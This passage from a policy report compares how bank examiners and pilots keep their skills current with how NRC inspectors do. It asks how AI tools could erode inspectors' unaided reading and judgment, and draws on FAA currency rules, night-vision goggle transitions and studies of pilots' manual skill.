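If nuclear examiners and cyber inspectors must practise because their work is irregular, the case for exempting other inspectors depends on their work being steady. The 2026 cuts weaken that case for regional engineering inspectors. AI tools could weaken it further, because an inspector who uses them can visit plants every month without ever reading the records unaided.

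### What the rules leave out about tools

Nothing in Appendix D1, including the three practice rules, requires anyone to work without software or AI. Doyle could use a chatbot to draft his scenario, transcribe the control-room conversation, match the applicant's actions to the critical steps and write the first version of his report. He would still have administered a complete operating test. He would at least have had to watch the applicant and think of follow-up questions during the scenario, which would be difficult to hand over to a tool today. A cyber inspector could hand over more, since much of her work is reading plans, procedures and records.

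An unaided week for cyber inspectors would have to exclude particular tools, such as one that flags suspicious settings or drafts findings, rather than all software. The NRC encourages these inspectors to use internal databases and risk models to choose samples, and suggests that they consult the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known software flaws.

The change for examiners could be small. The NRC could bar AI tools from the qualifying test and from the assessment after a missed year, since a chief examiner is already there to watch. Appendix C10 also prohibits the chief examiner from influencing a candidate's independent judgment of an applicant during the qualifying test, but it applies only to the chief examiner. The NRC could extend this safeguard to tools, because a grade suggested by a tool could influence that judgment in the same way.

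## How bank examiners are commissioned and kept up to date

US bank supervisors typically train an examiner for three years or more before granting a commission, and at least two of the three federal agencies also require a test. They expect commissioned examiners to keep training, but their published requirements don't include a minimum number of examinations or a later test. Commissioned bank examiners therefore face much the same requirements as reactor operations inspectors.

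Three federal agencies share the supervision of banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks and federal savings associations. It supervised 961 of them in September 2025, according to the OCC's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that are members of the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises those that are not. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026) reports that the FDIC supervises 2,772 of the country's 4,379 insured institutions.

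### What a bank examination involves

Examiners first use information the bank has sent in to decide where the risks probably lie. The team then divides the work, so that one person might review loans while another looks at the bank's investments or its exposure to changes in interest rates. According to a 2026 FDIC vacancy notice, trainees' tasks include reviewing capital and dividend plans, assessing simple securities, calculating ratios, drafting comments for the examination report and getting the bank's staff to commit to fixing problems.

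Examiners spend much of their effort on loan review. They pick a sample of loans and read each file, which contains the borrower's accounts, the collateral valuation and the payment record. They then judge whether the borrower is likely to repay and classify weak loans by severity.

Suppose an examiner named Nadia Brandt reviews a $6 million loan to a hotel owner who has never missed a payment. The hotel earned $400,000 last year, but the loan payments came to $520,000. She finds that the bank lent the owner another $150,000 in the spring, which he has been using to make payments on the first loan, so she classifies that loan as substandard. She also wants to know who approved the second loan and why the bank's own reviewers missed the connection. The answers reflect on the bank's management, and they could lower the bank's rating if the same loan officer has done this nine more times.

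The rating is called CAMELS, for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners combine these into an overall score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). They assign it at the end of each supervisory cycle, or sooner if something important changes.

Examiners do not always act on the problems they find. In its review of Republic First Bank's failure, the FDIC Office of Inspector General concluded that examiners had identified the risks but had not taken the supervisory action they should have. It had reported much the same about First Republic Bank. During the 2008–2011 crisis, FDIC examiners often spotted weak risk management but waited to act until the bank's capital had declined. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found weaknesses in the FDIC's procedures for escalating concerns. Better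 reading skills, with or without AI, would not have helped much in these cases because the examiners already knew about the risk.

### Earning a commission

The Federal Reserve has separate commissioning programmes for examiners of large institutions, community banks and compliance with consumer law. It described them in a letter to its regional Reserve Banks (Federal Reserve, 2017) and still names that letter as the basis of its examiner education. Trainees take courses and complete compulsory on-the-job training, and their Reserve Bank tracks their performance in both.

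Schmeling (2019) explains in *The Federal Reserve's Approach to Examination Staff Training* that trainees work on real assignments at banks under more experienced staff. He considers this work essential because seeing many kinds of bank helps trainees develop judgment. They finish with a proficiency test in their area of supervision, and the whole process typically takes three years or more. The Reserve Bank can then ask the Federal Reserve Board in Washington to grant the commission. Experienced recruits may skip parts of the programme if the Board agrees.

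OCC trainees prepare for the Uniform Commission Examination through courses, on-the-job assignments and a training plan they write with their managers. The OCC's *Continuous Learning and Career Development* describes the resulting commission as a sign that the examiner is qualified to examine national banks. It gives no duration for the training, but an older OCC recruitment page, *Entry Level Bank Examiner*, mentions several years of formal training. New recruits spend their first six to twelve months with a training team, according to slides from the OCC (2022). In an OCC profile, one recruit describes a team of four trainees and two leaders who typically spend two weeks at a bank and one in the office before the next rotation.

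The FDIC sets the firmest deadline. Trainees must meet every training benchmark and obtain a commission within 42 months, or they lose their jobs. Until they are commissioned, they work under a more experienced examiner, as described in the FDIC's *Financial Institution Specialist*. In 2012 the FDIC expected trainees to prepare every section of an examination report and run one practice examination as examiner-in-charge before taking its course on managing examinations. These requirements resemble the NRC's qualifying test for operator licensing examiners more closely than a written test does, because trainees have to do the whole job.

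All three agencies rely on years of supervised work, and the Federal Reserve and the OCC add a test. Agencies probably learn more about how an examiner will perform from the supervised work than from a test, but they need enough experienced examiners to supervise it. Neither the Federal Reserve nor the OCC says in its public description of its test whether candidates may use AI tools.

### What keeps a commission alive

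After commissioning, Federal Reserve examiners begin what the Fed calls continuing professional development. This includes classes, webinars and local training on the banks in a particular district, and examiners can specialise in areas such as information technology or wealth management. Schmeling explains that the aim is to keep examiners' skills current as the economy, the law and banks' products change. These courses mostly add new knowledge, so they may not reveal that an examiner has slowly become worse at reading loan files.

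Some of the training is mandatory, and it can include on-the-job work. But a Reserve Bank may waive mandatory requirements for an individual, subject to later review by the Board's staff. Under the Federal Reserve's letter, the Reserve Banks assess trainees' performance before the commission and monitor compliance with continuing development requirements afterward.

The OCC requires all its employees to keep training, and each employee agrees on a development plan with a supervisor every year. A supervisor who noticed that an examiner had not reviewed loans for two years could put that in the plan, but the OCC does not describe any rule requiring this.

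The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), a national association, certifies examiners who meet set requirements. To qualify as a Certified Cyber Security Examiner (CCSE), a full-time cyber examiner needs three years' experience and a general bank examiner needs five. Both must have taken part in at least ten technology or cybersecurity examinations and completed 96 hours of advanced courses in the previous three years. At least half of those hours must cover technical security risks.

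Applicants also write an account of how they meet each core competency, and a supervisor reviews and affirms it, an attestation CSBS relies on heavily. The competencies include drawing correct conclusions from data and writing accurate, grammatical comments, and an examiner could now use an AI tool to help with both. A supervisor who has seen only the finished work may not know how much of it the examiner did alone.

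To renew the certificate, an examiner needs 63 hours of continuing education every three years, or about two and a half working days a year. Up to 14 surplus hours carry over into the next period. CSBS also credits 63 hours for each approved technology certificate the examiner obtains or renews, so a single outside certificate can meet the whole requirement. An examiner who took part in ten examinations to qualify can renew three years later without taking part in any more. The NRC, by contrast, normally expects its cyber inspectors to spend at least a week on inspections in each three-year cycle.

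The CSBS's *Certified Large Institution Examiner (CLIE)* follows the same pattern. Applicants submit a portfolio of examinations and an attestation, but renewal again requires 63 hours of education.

| Credential | What an examiner needs to obtain it | What the examiner needs to keep it | Minimum number of later examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve commission | Courses, supervised work and a test | Continuing development, some of it mandatory | None published |
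| OCC commission | Courses, supervised work and a test | Further training and a yearly development plan | None published |
| FDIC commission | Courses, supervised work and training benchmarks | Not covered in its recruitment material | None published |
| State cyber certificate | Experience, ten examinations, courses and an attestation | 63 hours of education every three years | None |
| State large-institution certificate | A portfolio of examinations and an attestation | 63 hours of education every three years | None |

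None of the five has a published retest requirement either. The federal agencies' internal rules could be stricter. The Federal Reserve Board, for example, gives the Reserve Banks more detailed guidance than the 2017 letter contains. But if a minimum exists, the agencies do not mention it when describing their programmes to the public or to recruits.

The supervisors may have seen no need for a currency requirement because most commissioned examiners examine banks all year. The NRC probably reasoned the same way about its operations inspectors. For bank examiners, the argument holds only if there are enough examinations for all of them and they still do the difficult parts themselves.

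### Fewer examiners and fewer examinations

The FDIC and the OCC have each lost about a fifth of their staff. The OCC figures below are full-time equivalents for fiscal years, and those for 2026 are estimates.

| Staff | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDIC, whole agency | Over 6,300 in early 2025 | Just over 5,000 on 1 January 2026 | About −20% |
| OCC, whole agency | 3,482 in 2025 | 2,767 in 2026 | −21% |
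| OCC, supervision only | 3,090 in 2025 | 2,455 in 2026 | −21% |

At the FDIC, 593 people accepted the government's deferred resignation offer, 289 took early retirement or a separation payment, and 481 left in other ways, largely through normal turnover. The agency also planned to shed nearly 330 compliance and risk examiners, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDIC Workforce Cuts Won’t Detract From Agency Mission, Hill Says* (2025). According to RegReport's *DOGE cuts to FDIC workforce live on in ’26 operating budget* (2025), the agency's 2026 budget is $2.49 billion, down 16.4%, and the agency attributes the cut to its smaller workforce.

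The OCC's staff losses may be greater than the table shows. Bloomberg Law's *OCC Preparing for New Round of Job Cuts as Top Officials Depart* (2026) reports that the agency told staff in June it would offer buyouts to reduce the need for layoffs. Central Banking's *How staff exodus could leave the OCC high and dry* describes plans to cut headcount by almost a third, with some teams losing well over two-thirds of their staff.

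The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, is an extreme case. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed OIG report outlines Trump administration efforts to scale back CFPB* (2026) summarises an inspector general's finding that stop-work orders temporarily halted supervision and enforcement work. The administration also tried to eliminate more than 1,400 of the bureau's jobs, about 87%, but the courts have paused the dismissals. Even staff who kept their jobs could have lost practice during the stoppage.

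The agencies have also cut back on examinations. The FDIC now conducts compliance examinations less often at most banks with assets between $350 million and $3 billion. It also plans fewer targeted reviews and fewer dedicated examiners at banks with assets of $10 billion to $30 billion. The OCC has dropped fixed examination requirements that its own policy had set for community banks. On 28 September, the head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, said he was limiting the number of days examiners can spend at the banks they oversee (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). Such a limit could be a big change for examiners of the largest banks, who worked full-time on the premises in 2022.

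The agencies argue that they can do their core work with fewer people. Travis Hill, now the FDIC's chairman, said in December 2025 that the agency had looked for cuts that wouldn't sacrifice its main responsibilities. The FDIC says it will have enough examiners for every full-scope examination the law requires, and that it supervises fewer banks than it used to. PYMNTS's *OCC Aims to Relax Regulations Covering Community Banks* (2026) reports Gould's argument that most community banks are well managed and avoid risk. The OCC therefore wants examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and adapt each examination to the bank's size and complexity.

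There is some evidence that supervision can safely shrink. In September 2025, 93% of the banks the OCC supervises had a rating of 1 or 2, and 98% counted as well capitalised. The share rated 1 or 2 had fallen from 96% in 2021 but was still above the agency's 90% target. However, ratings are an awkward measure of whether supervision can shrink safely, because examiners produce them, and the ratings might well improve if examiners began to miss more problems.

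The FDIC Office of Inspector General is more cautious. It accepts that reorganisation can improve efficiency and that banks were generally healthy in late 2025. But it warns that unknown risks could emerge quickly and require more frequent and rigorous examinations, and it says the full effect of the staff cuts is not yet clear.

Each examiner gets less practice only if examinations fall faster than the number of examiners. Suppose ten examiners in a field office lead 40 examinations a year, or four each. If the office loses two examiners, the average stays at four if examinations fall to 32, but drops to three if they fall to 24. If the OCC's workload had stayed the same, its remaining supervision staff would each have about 26% more work. Bank examiners may therefore get as much practice as before, or more, unlike the NRC's regional engineering inspectors, whose hours on engineering inspections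 are due to fall by nearly 80%.

The loss of experienced staff is a more definite problem. In February 2026, 797 of the FDIC's remaining employees, or 17%, were eligible to retire that year. The agency cannot replace a commissioned examiner quickly, because training takes about three years and many trainees leave sooner. An FDIC assessment from March 2023 found 15.4% turnover among examiners with two years of training, compared with 4.3% among other employees with two years' service, according to RegReport's *Report finds workplace environment in wake of sexual harassment charges* (2024).

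In 2025 the inspector general told the FDIC to compare its staff's skills with its legal obligations and address critical gaps, as quoted in American Banker's *FDIC struggling with attrition, unresolved workplace issues*. A count of recent examinations would add little to that comparison, because an examiner who has worked through a banking crisis and one commissioned last spring would have the same count if each had led four examinations that year.

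### Where AI tools enter the work

A bank examination consists largely of reading, calculating and writing, so AI tools could do more of the work in a bank examination than in a reactor inspection. The European Central Bank's tools already help its supervisors choose targets, read documents and manage findings. As PostTrade 360 and iason describe them, none of these tools decides a bank's rating. But supervisors who rely on the tools' output will base their judgment partly on what the tools selected.

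A tool that screened every loan for late payments would have missed Nadia's hotel loan, because the owner always paid on time. A better tool, which matched borrowers across all the bank's loans, might have found the second loan and the nine similar cases in seconds. Nadia would have needed days to do that by hand, if she had thought of it at all. The matching tool would protect the bank's customers better. But if she had only the late-payment tool, somebody would still have to know how to read a loan file and have a reason to open this one.

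It is harder to say what AI tools, if any, US examiners use. The FDIC's vacancy notice for trainees does not mention AI tools in its list of tasks, but a vacancy notice would not normally list software. Reuters reported that the Treasury, the OCC's parent department, stopped using Anthropic's products in 2026, but this does not establish that OCC examiners had been using them. In its chapter on supervision, the FDIC's inspector general discusses AI as something that banks use and must manage, but not as a tool for examiners.

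The OCC's budget is consistent with a shift from people to technology but doesn't prove one. Between fiscal years 2025 and 2027, the agency expects its staff to fall by 21% and its spending on operating and maintaining equipment to rise by 26%, from about $80 million to $100 million. The OCC does not break down how much of that spending would go to AI or to systems that examiners use.

Fewer staff and shorter visits would give an agency more reason to adopt AI tools that summarise documents, because examiners would have to learn more from documents and there would be fewer people to read them. The agency would also need specialists to check the tools, and the OCC may have fewer of those as well. *Risk.net* reported in *Brain drain at OCC raises concerns about US model supervision* that the agency's quantitative teams faced heavy cuts, which would reduce its capacity to validate banks' models.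 The same kind of expertise would be useful for testing an examiner's AI tool.

Trainees have the most to lose if AI tools arrive without a rule on unaided work. Reading the bank's documents before a visit, calculating ratios, and drafting and proofreading comments are among the easiest tasks to hand to an AI tool, and they are how trainees learn the job. An experienced examiner who stops doing these tasks may lose a skill, as happened at an accounting firm that handed part of its work to software, but a trainee may never acquire it. Someone who joined the FDIC in September 2026 would have until March 2030 to obtain a commission, and could spend all of that time working with AI tools. A test taken without them at the end of training would show whether the trainee had learned to work unaided, but only after about three years of training.

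## What pilot currency rules count

A US pilot who has passed her tests may carry passengers only if she has also landed an aircraft recently. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has several requirements of this kind, while the NRC and the bank supervisors publish few. The landing rule is the best known, but a less familiar rule for pilots who wear night vision goggles is closest to the situation of an inspector who uses an AI tool.

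### Three landings in 90 days

The basic rule, section 61.57 of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR, *§ 61.57 Recent flight experience*), requires a pilot in command to have made three takeoffs and three landings in the preceding 90 days before carrying passengers. The pilot must have been the "sole manipulator" of the controls and used an aircraft of the same category and class, such as a single-engine airplane. If the aircraft requires its own rating, as an airliner does, the landings must be in that type.

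Suppose a pilot last made three landings on 1 March. She can take her brother flying until 30 May. By 10 June she can no longer carry him, but she may still fly alone, so she flies three circuits of the airfield, landing after each, and picks him up the same afternoon. If she feels rusty, she can take an instructor on the circuits, provided nobody else is on board.

To carry passengers at night, Marsh needs three takeoffs and three landings to a full stop, all between an hour after sunset and an hour before sunrise. The FAA lets commercial pilots of turbine airplanes that need a crew of two spread the three night landings over six months if they have 1,500 total flight hours, are current by day, and have flown the type for 15 hours in the past 90 days.

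To fly in cloud, a pilot must, in the six calendar months before the month of the flight, have performed and logged six instrument approaches, which are descents towards a runway using instruments. In the same period, she must also have practised holding, which means circling in a set pattern while waiting, and following courses with electronic navigation. She can do these tasks in cloud, or in clear weather with a device that blocks her view outside.

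If Marsh completes these tasks in January 2026, they count until the end of July. From August she may not fly in cloud as pilot in command, though she can make up the missing tasks in clear weather. If she has not done so by the end of January 2027, practice alone is no longer enough and she has to pass an instrument proficiency check.

The FAA's *Instrument Rating* (2023), the standard for the original test, also lists what the check must cover. The pilot flies holding patterns, recovers from unusual attitudes, flies several kinds of approach and handles the loss of her main instruments. Before the final descent of an approach, she must stay within 100 feet of her altitude and 10 knots of her speed. The FAA expects candidates to understand the risk of confusing currency with proficiency, a distinction that inspection agencies rarely spell out.

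Pilots can use simulators instead of aircraft for much of the experience that currency rules require. The FAA counts simulated landings only if pilots do them in an approved device as part of an approved training-centre course. Its rules for instrument practice are looser, allowing any mix of aircraft and suitable training devices.

### How airline pilots get back

Airline pilots who comply with a separate set of rules are exempt from section 61.57 when they fly for their employer. Under the eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, every required pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings within the preceding 90 days, either in the type of airplane or in a sufficiently advanced simulator. The duty falls on the airline as well as the pilot, because the airline may not roster anyone who has not met this requirement.

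Unlike Marsh, an airline pilot who lapses can't regain currency alone. She must make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. At least one landing must follow an approach to the lowest limit the airline is authorised to use on an instrument landing system (ILS), which guides aircraft to the runway by radio. The check pilot must then certify that she is proficient, and can ask for more manoeuvres first. Regaining currency tests more than the routine count does, because a pilot who never lapses need not include an engine failure in her three takeoffs.

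All these rules require a pilot to practice a set number of times within a set period, in a way that matches the work. A pilot who falls short loses a privilege, and the rules specify how to regain it.

| Activity | Count | Window | What must match | Lost on lapse | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying passengers by day | 3 takeoffs and landings | 90 days | Category, class and any required type | Carrying passengers | Make the missing landings |
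| Carrying passengers at night | 3 takeoffs and full-stop landings | 90 days | The same, and darkness | Carrying passengers at night | Make the missing landings at night |
| Flying in cloud | 6 approaches, plus holding and tracking | 6 calendar months | Category of aircraft | Flying in cloud as pilot in command | Make up the tasks; after six more months, pass a check |
| Flying for an airline | 3 takeoffs and landings | 90 days | Type of airplane | Serving as a required pilot on that type | 3 takeoffs and landings under a check pilot |

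Pilot currency rules are stricter about equipment and timing than the NRC's yearly test for operator licensing examiners, which can be on any reactor design and at any point in the calendar year. A pilot's recent experience must be in a matching aircraft and within the 90 days before each flight.

The rules are probably easier to enforce because a lapsed pilot loses only a narrow privilege. When Marsh's currency lapses, she loses an afternoon with her brother. An agency that barred a lapsed inspector from all independent work would have to find someone else to do her inspections, and her supervisor would have a strong reason to ask for an exception.

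### What the autopilot may do

Section 61.57 does not require pilots to fly any set share of their hours by hand. If Marsh flew for 40 hours in 90 days and used the autopilot for 38 of them, three landings would still keep her current. The FAA addresses other hand flying through advice, which the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) summarises as keeping up manual skill while using automation where it helps.

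The FAA's *Legal Interpretation on the Application of 14 CFR §§ 61.51*, a letter to a pilot named Daniel Murphy, treats managing an autopilot as equivalent to manipulating the controls, so a pilot may log time as "sole manipulator" while the autopilot is flying. The letter concerns the logbook rule, section 61.51, and does not address whether an automatic landing counts towards the three required landings, though its reasoning suggests that one might. The question rarely matters for most private pilots, because few light aircraft can land themselves in normal use.

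The wording for instrument approaches is even looser. In 2012, flight instructor John Collins asked the FAA whether he could count landings that his students flew. The FAA said no, because the landing rule requires the pilot to be the sole manipulator of the controls. The instrument rule requires only that the pilot have "performed and logged" the tasks, and the FAA had already allowed instructors to count approaches that a student flew in real instrument conditions. An instructor can thus stay current on approaches without touching the controls. AOPA's *Logging flight time and instrument experience when the autopilot is engaged*, by staff attorney Jared Allen, infers that approaches flown on autopilot would also count, though Allen suggests flying a few by hand to stay proficient.

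An inspection rule that asked only for work "performed and logged" would have the same gap.

The FAA requires pilots to fly without automation in a few cases, mostly during tests. The instrument rating test standard requires one approach without the autopilot. The proficiency check covers the same approach tasks, so a pilot whose instrument currency has lapsed long enough to need the check should have to fly one by hand, while a pilot who has stayed current need not. AOPA's *It's not cheating!* notes that candidates may use the autopilot for the rest of the test. Under a rule in the eCFR, charter pilots whom the FAA allows to fly with an autopilot in place of a co-pilot must show during their instrument check that they can manage both with and without the autopilot.

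The nearest thing to a minimum share applies to landings in very poor visibility, for which pilots need a special authorisation. According to J. J. Keller's *§ 61.67 Category II pilot authorization requirements*, a compliance publisher's copy of the rule, a pilot who has not passed the test for this authorisation in the past 12 months must have flown six ILS approaches in the past six months to take it. At least three of them must have been flown without an approach coupler, a device that steers the aircraft along the radio beam. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) has the same condition for Category III, the next authorisation up. The requirement is a minimum count rather than a share, so a pilot who flies 40 such approaches in six months still needs only three without the coupler, or 7.5%.

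### Goggles on, goggles off

Night vision goggles amplify faint light so that a pilot can see the ground in the dark. The FAA adopted its training and currency requirements for them in a final rule printed in the Federal Register (2009), and the currency part is now paragraph (f) of section 61.57. To use goggles with passengers on board, the pilot must have done the following at the controls, on goggle flights, in the two calendar months before the month of the flight:

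- three takeoffs and landings, each with a climb, cruise, descent and approach, if she wants to wear the goggles for takeoff and landing
- three hovering tasks, if she wants to wear them while hovering a helicopter or similar aircraft
- three departures from an area and three arrivals
- three transitions from aided flight to unaided flight and back
- three goggle operations in all, or six in a helicopter or similar aircraft

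"Aided" here means that the pilot uses the goggles to keep sight of the ground, and "unaided" means that she does not. She must have completed the tasks within the past two calendar months to carry passengers with goggles, or within the past four to use them without passengers. A helicopter pilot who completes every task in January can carry passengers with goggles until the end of March and use them without passengers until the end of May. During April and May, she can repeat the tasks without passengers so that she can carry them again.

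The alternative to logging the tasks is a goggle proficiency check. An examiner, an instructor or any pilot who is current on goggles can give it, so it is easy to arrange. The check uses the training tasks in the eCFR's *§ 61.31 Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements*, including normal, abnormal and emergency flying with goggles. Transitions are not a separate item on that list, although a simulated goggle failure would involve one. A pilot who relied on checks might therefore get less practice at transitions than one who logged the tasks.

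Switching from night-vision goggles to unaided flight is difficult partly because pilots' eyes need time to adapt to the dark, as an FAA safety leaflet warns. The leaflet also warns that goggles affect depth perception and narrow the field of view. Even a pilot who flies well both with and without goggles can be in trouble for the first minute after the goggles fail.

The FAA does not require pilots to practise such transitions to stay current with every visual aid. Some aircraft have an enhanced flight vision system, which shows the pilot a sensor image of the runway in poor visibility. The eCFR's *§ 61.66 Enhanced Flight Vision System Pilot Requirements* requires six approaches with the system in six calendar months to stay current, and none without it. Pilots practise moving from the sensor image to natural vision in their initial training and in the refresher course required after a long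 lapse.

### From goggles to inspection tools

The landing rule would do little for an inspector who uses AI, because it measures only whether she has done the job recently. Ruth Hallam inspected every month with her tool and would have passed easily. The goggle rule is designed for pilots who will keep using goggles, and it requires them to practise without them during the same flights. They also practise for the situation an agency should worry about most, when the tool stops or its user decides not to trust it halfway through a task.

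Hallam might make a transition while screening 300 problem reports before a visit. The tool would summarise the first 100, she would read the next 100 herself, and the tool would summarise the last 100. Afterwards she would run it on the batch she read by hand and compare the results. She could then see whether she missed anything the tool flagged, such as a valve failure, and the agency could see whether the tool left out anything she caught. Pilots get no such comparison from taking off their goggles. She has to read the batch before running the tool on it, because once she has seen the tool's summary she can no longer read those reports unaided.

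The FAA does not say how long the unaided part of a transition must last. A short stretch may be enough for a pilot, since much of the difficulty comes in the first minutes. But an inspector could close the tool, read two reports, reopen it and log a transition with almost no benefit. An inspection rule would have to specify an amount of unaided reading. At three minutes a report, Hallam's batch of 100 would take her five hours.

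The penalty for lapsed goggle currency would work badly for inspectors. A pilot who lapses can no longer use night-vision goggles and must fly at night without them, which the FAA treats as the ordinary way to fly. Its night landing rule does not mention goggles. If an agency took the tool away from Hallam because she had not practised without it, she would have to do all her reading in the way she was least prepared for. It would be safer to let her keep the tool and have a colleague recheck her work until she had caught up on practice, or to take it away only while somebody supervised her.

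Most of the goggle tasks are meant to keep pilots safe while they use the goggles. Only the transitions involve flying without them, and three every two months are unlikely to preserve the whole skill of flying unaided at night. An agency that wanted inspectors to be able to work for weeks without a tool, as they might have to after a government ban, would need to require more than transitions.

Pilots also find out quickly when something is wrong. Goggles that fail usually go dark, and everyone on board notices a bad landing. An AI tool gives no such sign when it omits reports, and Hallam could miss the same reports when reading the batch by hand and still log the transition as complete. Someone else would have to reread some of her batches, or plant a known finding in them, before the agency could treat her log as evidence of what she can do.

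## Why the FAA advises against quotas for manual flying

The FAA requires pilots to log a minimum number of landings, instrument approaches and tasks with night-vision goggles, but it advises airlines against setting a minimum amount of hand flying. This advice matters to inspection agencies because a rule that pilots must hand-fly ten hours a month has the same form as a rule that inspectors must do ten inspections a year without AI tools. The FAA would accept a quota only if validated scientific evidence supported it, and the main studies of pilots' manual skill do not provide that evidence. The studies do suggest that some skills fade, and surveys and flight data suggest that pilots do little hand flying when airlines and captains decide how much to do.

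### Where the advice came from

In 2014 the FAA set up the Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ACT ARC), through which the aviation industry recommends changes to airline training. One of its working groups drafted guidance on manual flying, which the committee adopted unanimously in 2016. In *Recommendation 16-9*, the group advised airlines to avoid quotas, such as ten hours a month, "unless based on scientific evidence". It said it knew of no current evidence for a specific target and that the topic should be revisited if any appeared.

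The FAA passed the advice on to airlines in a May 2017 safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency*, but left out the explanation, which was that nobody knew the right number. It repeated the advice in Advisory Circular 120-123, *Flightpath Management* (2022), this time making "validated scientific evidence" a condition for any number. The FAA does not report in either document that an airline tried a quota and found that it did harm.

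The circular has no legal force, so an airline may set a quota. The warning covers only line operations, meaning an airline's everyday flights, but in simulator training the FAA prescribes manoeuvres that pilots must fly by hand.

The advice still stands. In January 2026 the FAA listed the circular as active, and in November the FAA's *Flight Standards Service* page showed no revision of it among the drafts open for comment. The agency may still expand it. While the circular was a draft, Aviation Daily's *FAA Plans To Build On Flight Path Management Guidance* reported that a senior official saw it as a first edition.

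European regulators are more cautious about hand flying with passengers aboard. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) revised its own bulletin in June 2025 and had not replaced it a year later, according to EASA's record. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages hand flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. EASA sets no quota, but it wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise, write those conditions into their manuals, and use recorded flight data to check how hand flying affects precision.

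The Regional Aviation Safety Group – Pan America (RASG-PA), which works under the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, does not call for quotas either. Its *Manual Flight Operations* (2024) recommends that airlines tell crews which conditions or scenarios are suitable for practice. *ICAO Study*, by Massy-Beresford and Broderick, reports that an ICAO working group found that many pilots rely too much on automation and that training and guidance have not kept up.

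### What the FAA wants instead

In the circular, the FAA asks airlines to permit and encourage hand flying on ordinary flights. It says pilots should at least periodically hand-fly a whole departure and a whole arrival, and could hand-fly an entire flight. They should also practise with different combinations of the autopilot, the autothrottle (which controls engine power) and the flight director (which shows the pilot how to steer). The FAA warns that airlines that insist too much on automation may weaken their pilots' manual skills.

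The captain decides when to fly by hand, and the crew should first consider the weather, terrain, time of day, traffic, condition of the aircraft, demands of air traffic control, and their own fatigue and experience. The FAA tells airlines to avoid blanket rules such as "shall never manually fly at night" because they prevent the captain from weighing these factors. The warning about quotas comes next in the same list, without a separate reason. The FAA probably has the same concern, that a captain with a quota to meet would hand-fly when she otherwise would not.

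For long flights, the FAA comes close to asking for a minimum amount of manual flying. These flights carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest, and some pilots get little time at the controls. The FAA says airlines should have specific policies that give these pilots hands-on flying "on a consistent basis". An airline would find it hard to check this without counting something, such as how many pilots had gone a month without hands-on flying.

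The FAA is more prescriptive about training. The exercises that airline pilots must practise by hand include slow flight, recovery from a stall, a takeoff with a simulated engine failure, flight with unreliable airspeed readings, and a complete descent, arrival and landing. But many of the required exercises are familiar and repetitive, and the FAA cautions that they may not measure a pilot's true skill. It wants airlines to add situations that pilots don't expect, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

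A pilot who takes over for only the last few miles, with the aircraft already set up to land, shows mainly that she can steer. If she takes over 20 miles out, she must also plan the descent, manage her speed and height, and brief her colleague while she flies.

Some evidence suggests that pilots' performance in familiar exercises can be misleading. In a 2013 study, NASA researchers gave pilots emergencies both in the scripted form that airlines often use and in less predictable circumstances. They concluded that what pilots learn in training may not carry over well to real flights, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. If so, a high count of completed exercises would be weak evidence of skill, whether pilots did them voluntarily or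 to meet a quota.

### How much practice is enough

Research on how pilots lose skill goes back at least to 1971, when Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots had lost surprisingly little of their ability to control the aircraft, but their mental skills, such as recalling procedures and picturing the aircraft's position, had deteriorated significantly. The researchers concluded that mental skills need more frequent practice, however well the pilot first learned them.

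*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined whether something similar happens to pilots who fly regularly but let automation do much of the flying. The researchers recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, for simulator sessions at NASA. The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches, in which the crew breaks off a landing and climbs away. They sometimes used the autopilot and sometimes flew by hand, either following the flight director or using only the basic instruments. The researchers counted errors large enough to matter, such as straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed.

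The pilots mostly flew well by hand, although only two said they ever practised without the flight director. During arrivals they missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds on basic instruments and 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had more trouble in the hurried missed approach, where they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two manual conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

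The researchers then took away the flight management computer, which follows a stored route, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacon. All 16 had learned this in early training, but none still practised it.

| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
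| Identifying the point at which to break off the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the correct heading after breaking off | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the whole sequence without an error. Nearly all the pilots could still work the equipment, but many lost track of where they were or what they had to do next.

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of failed instruments. When they made the altimeter lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off. Eight pilots set off the warning at least four times. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the others.

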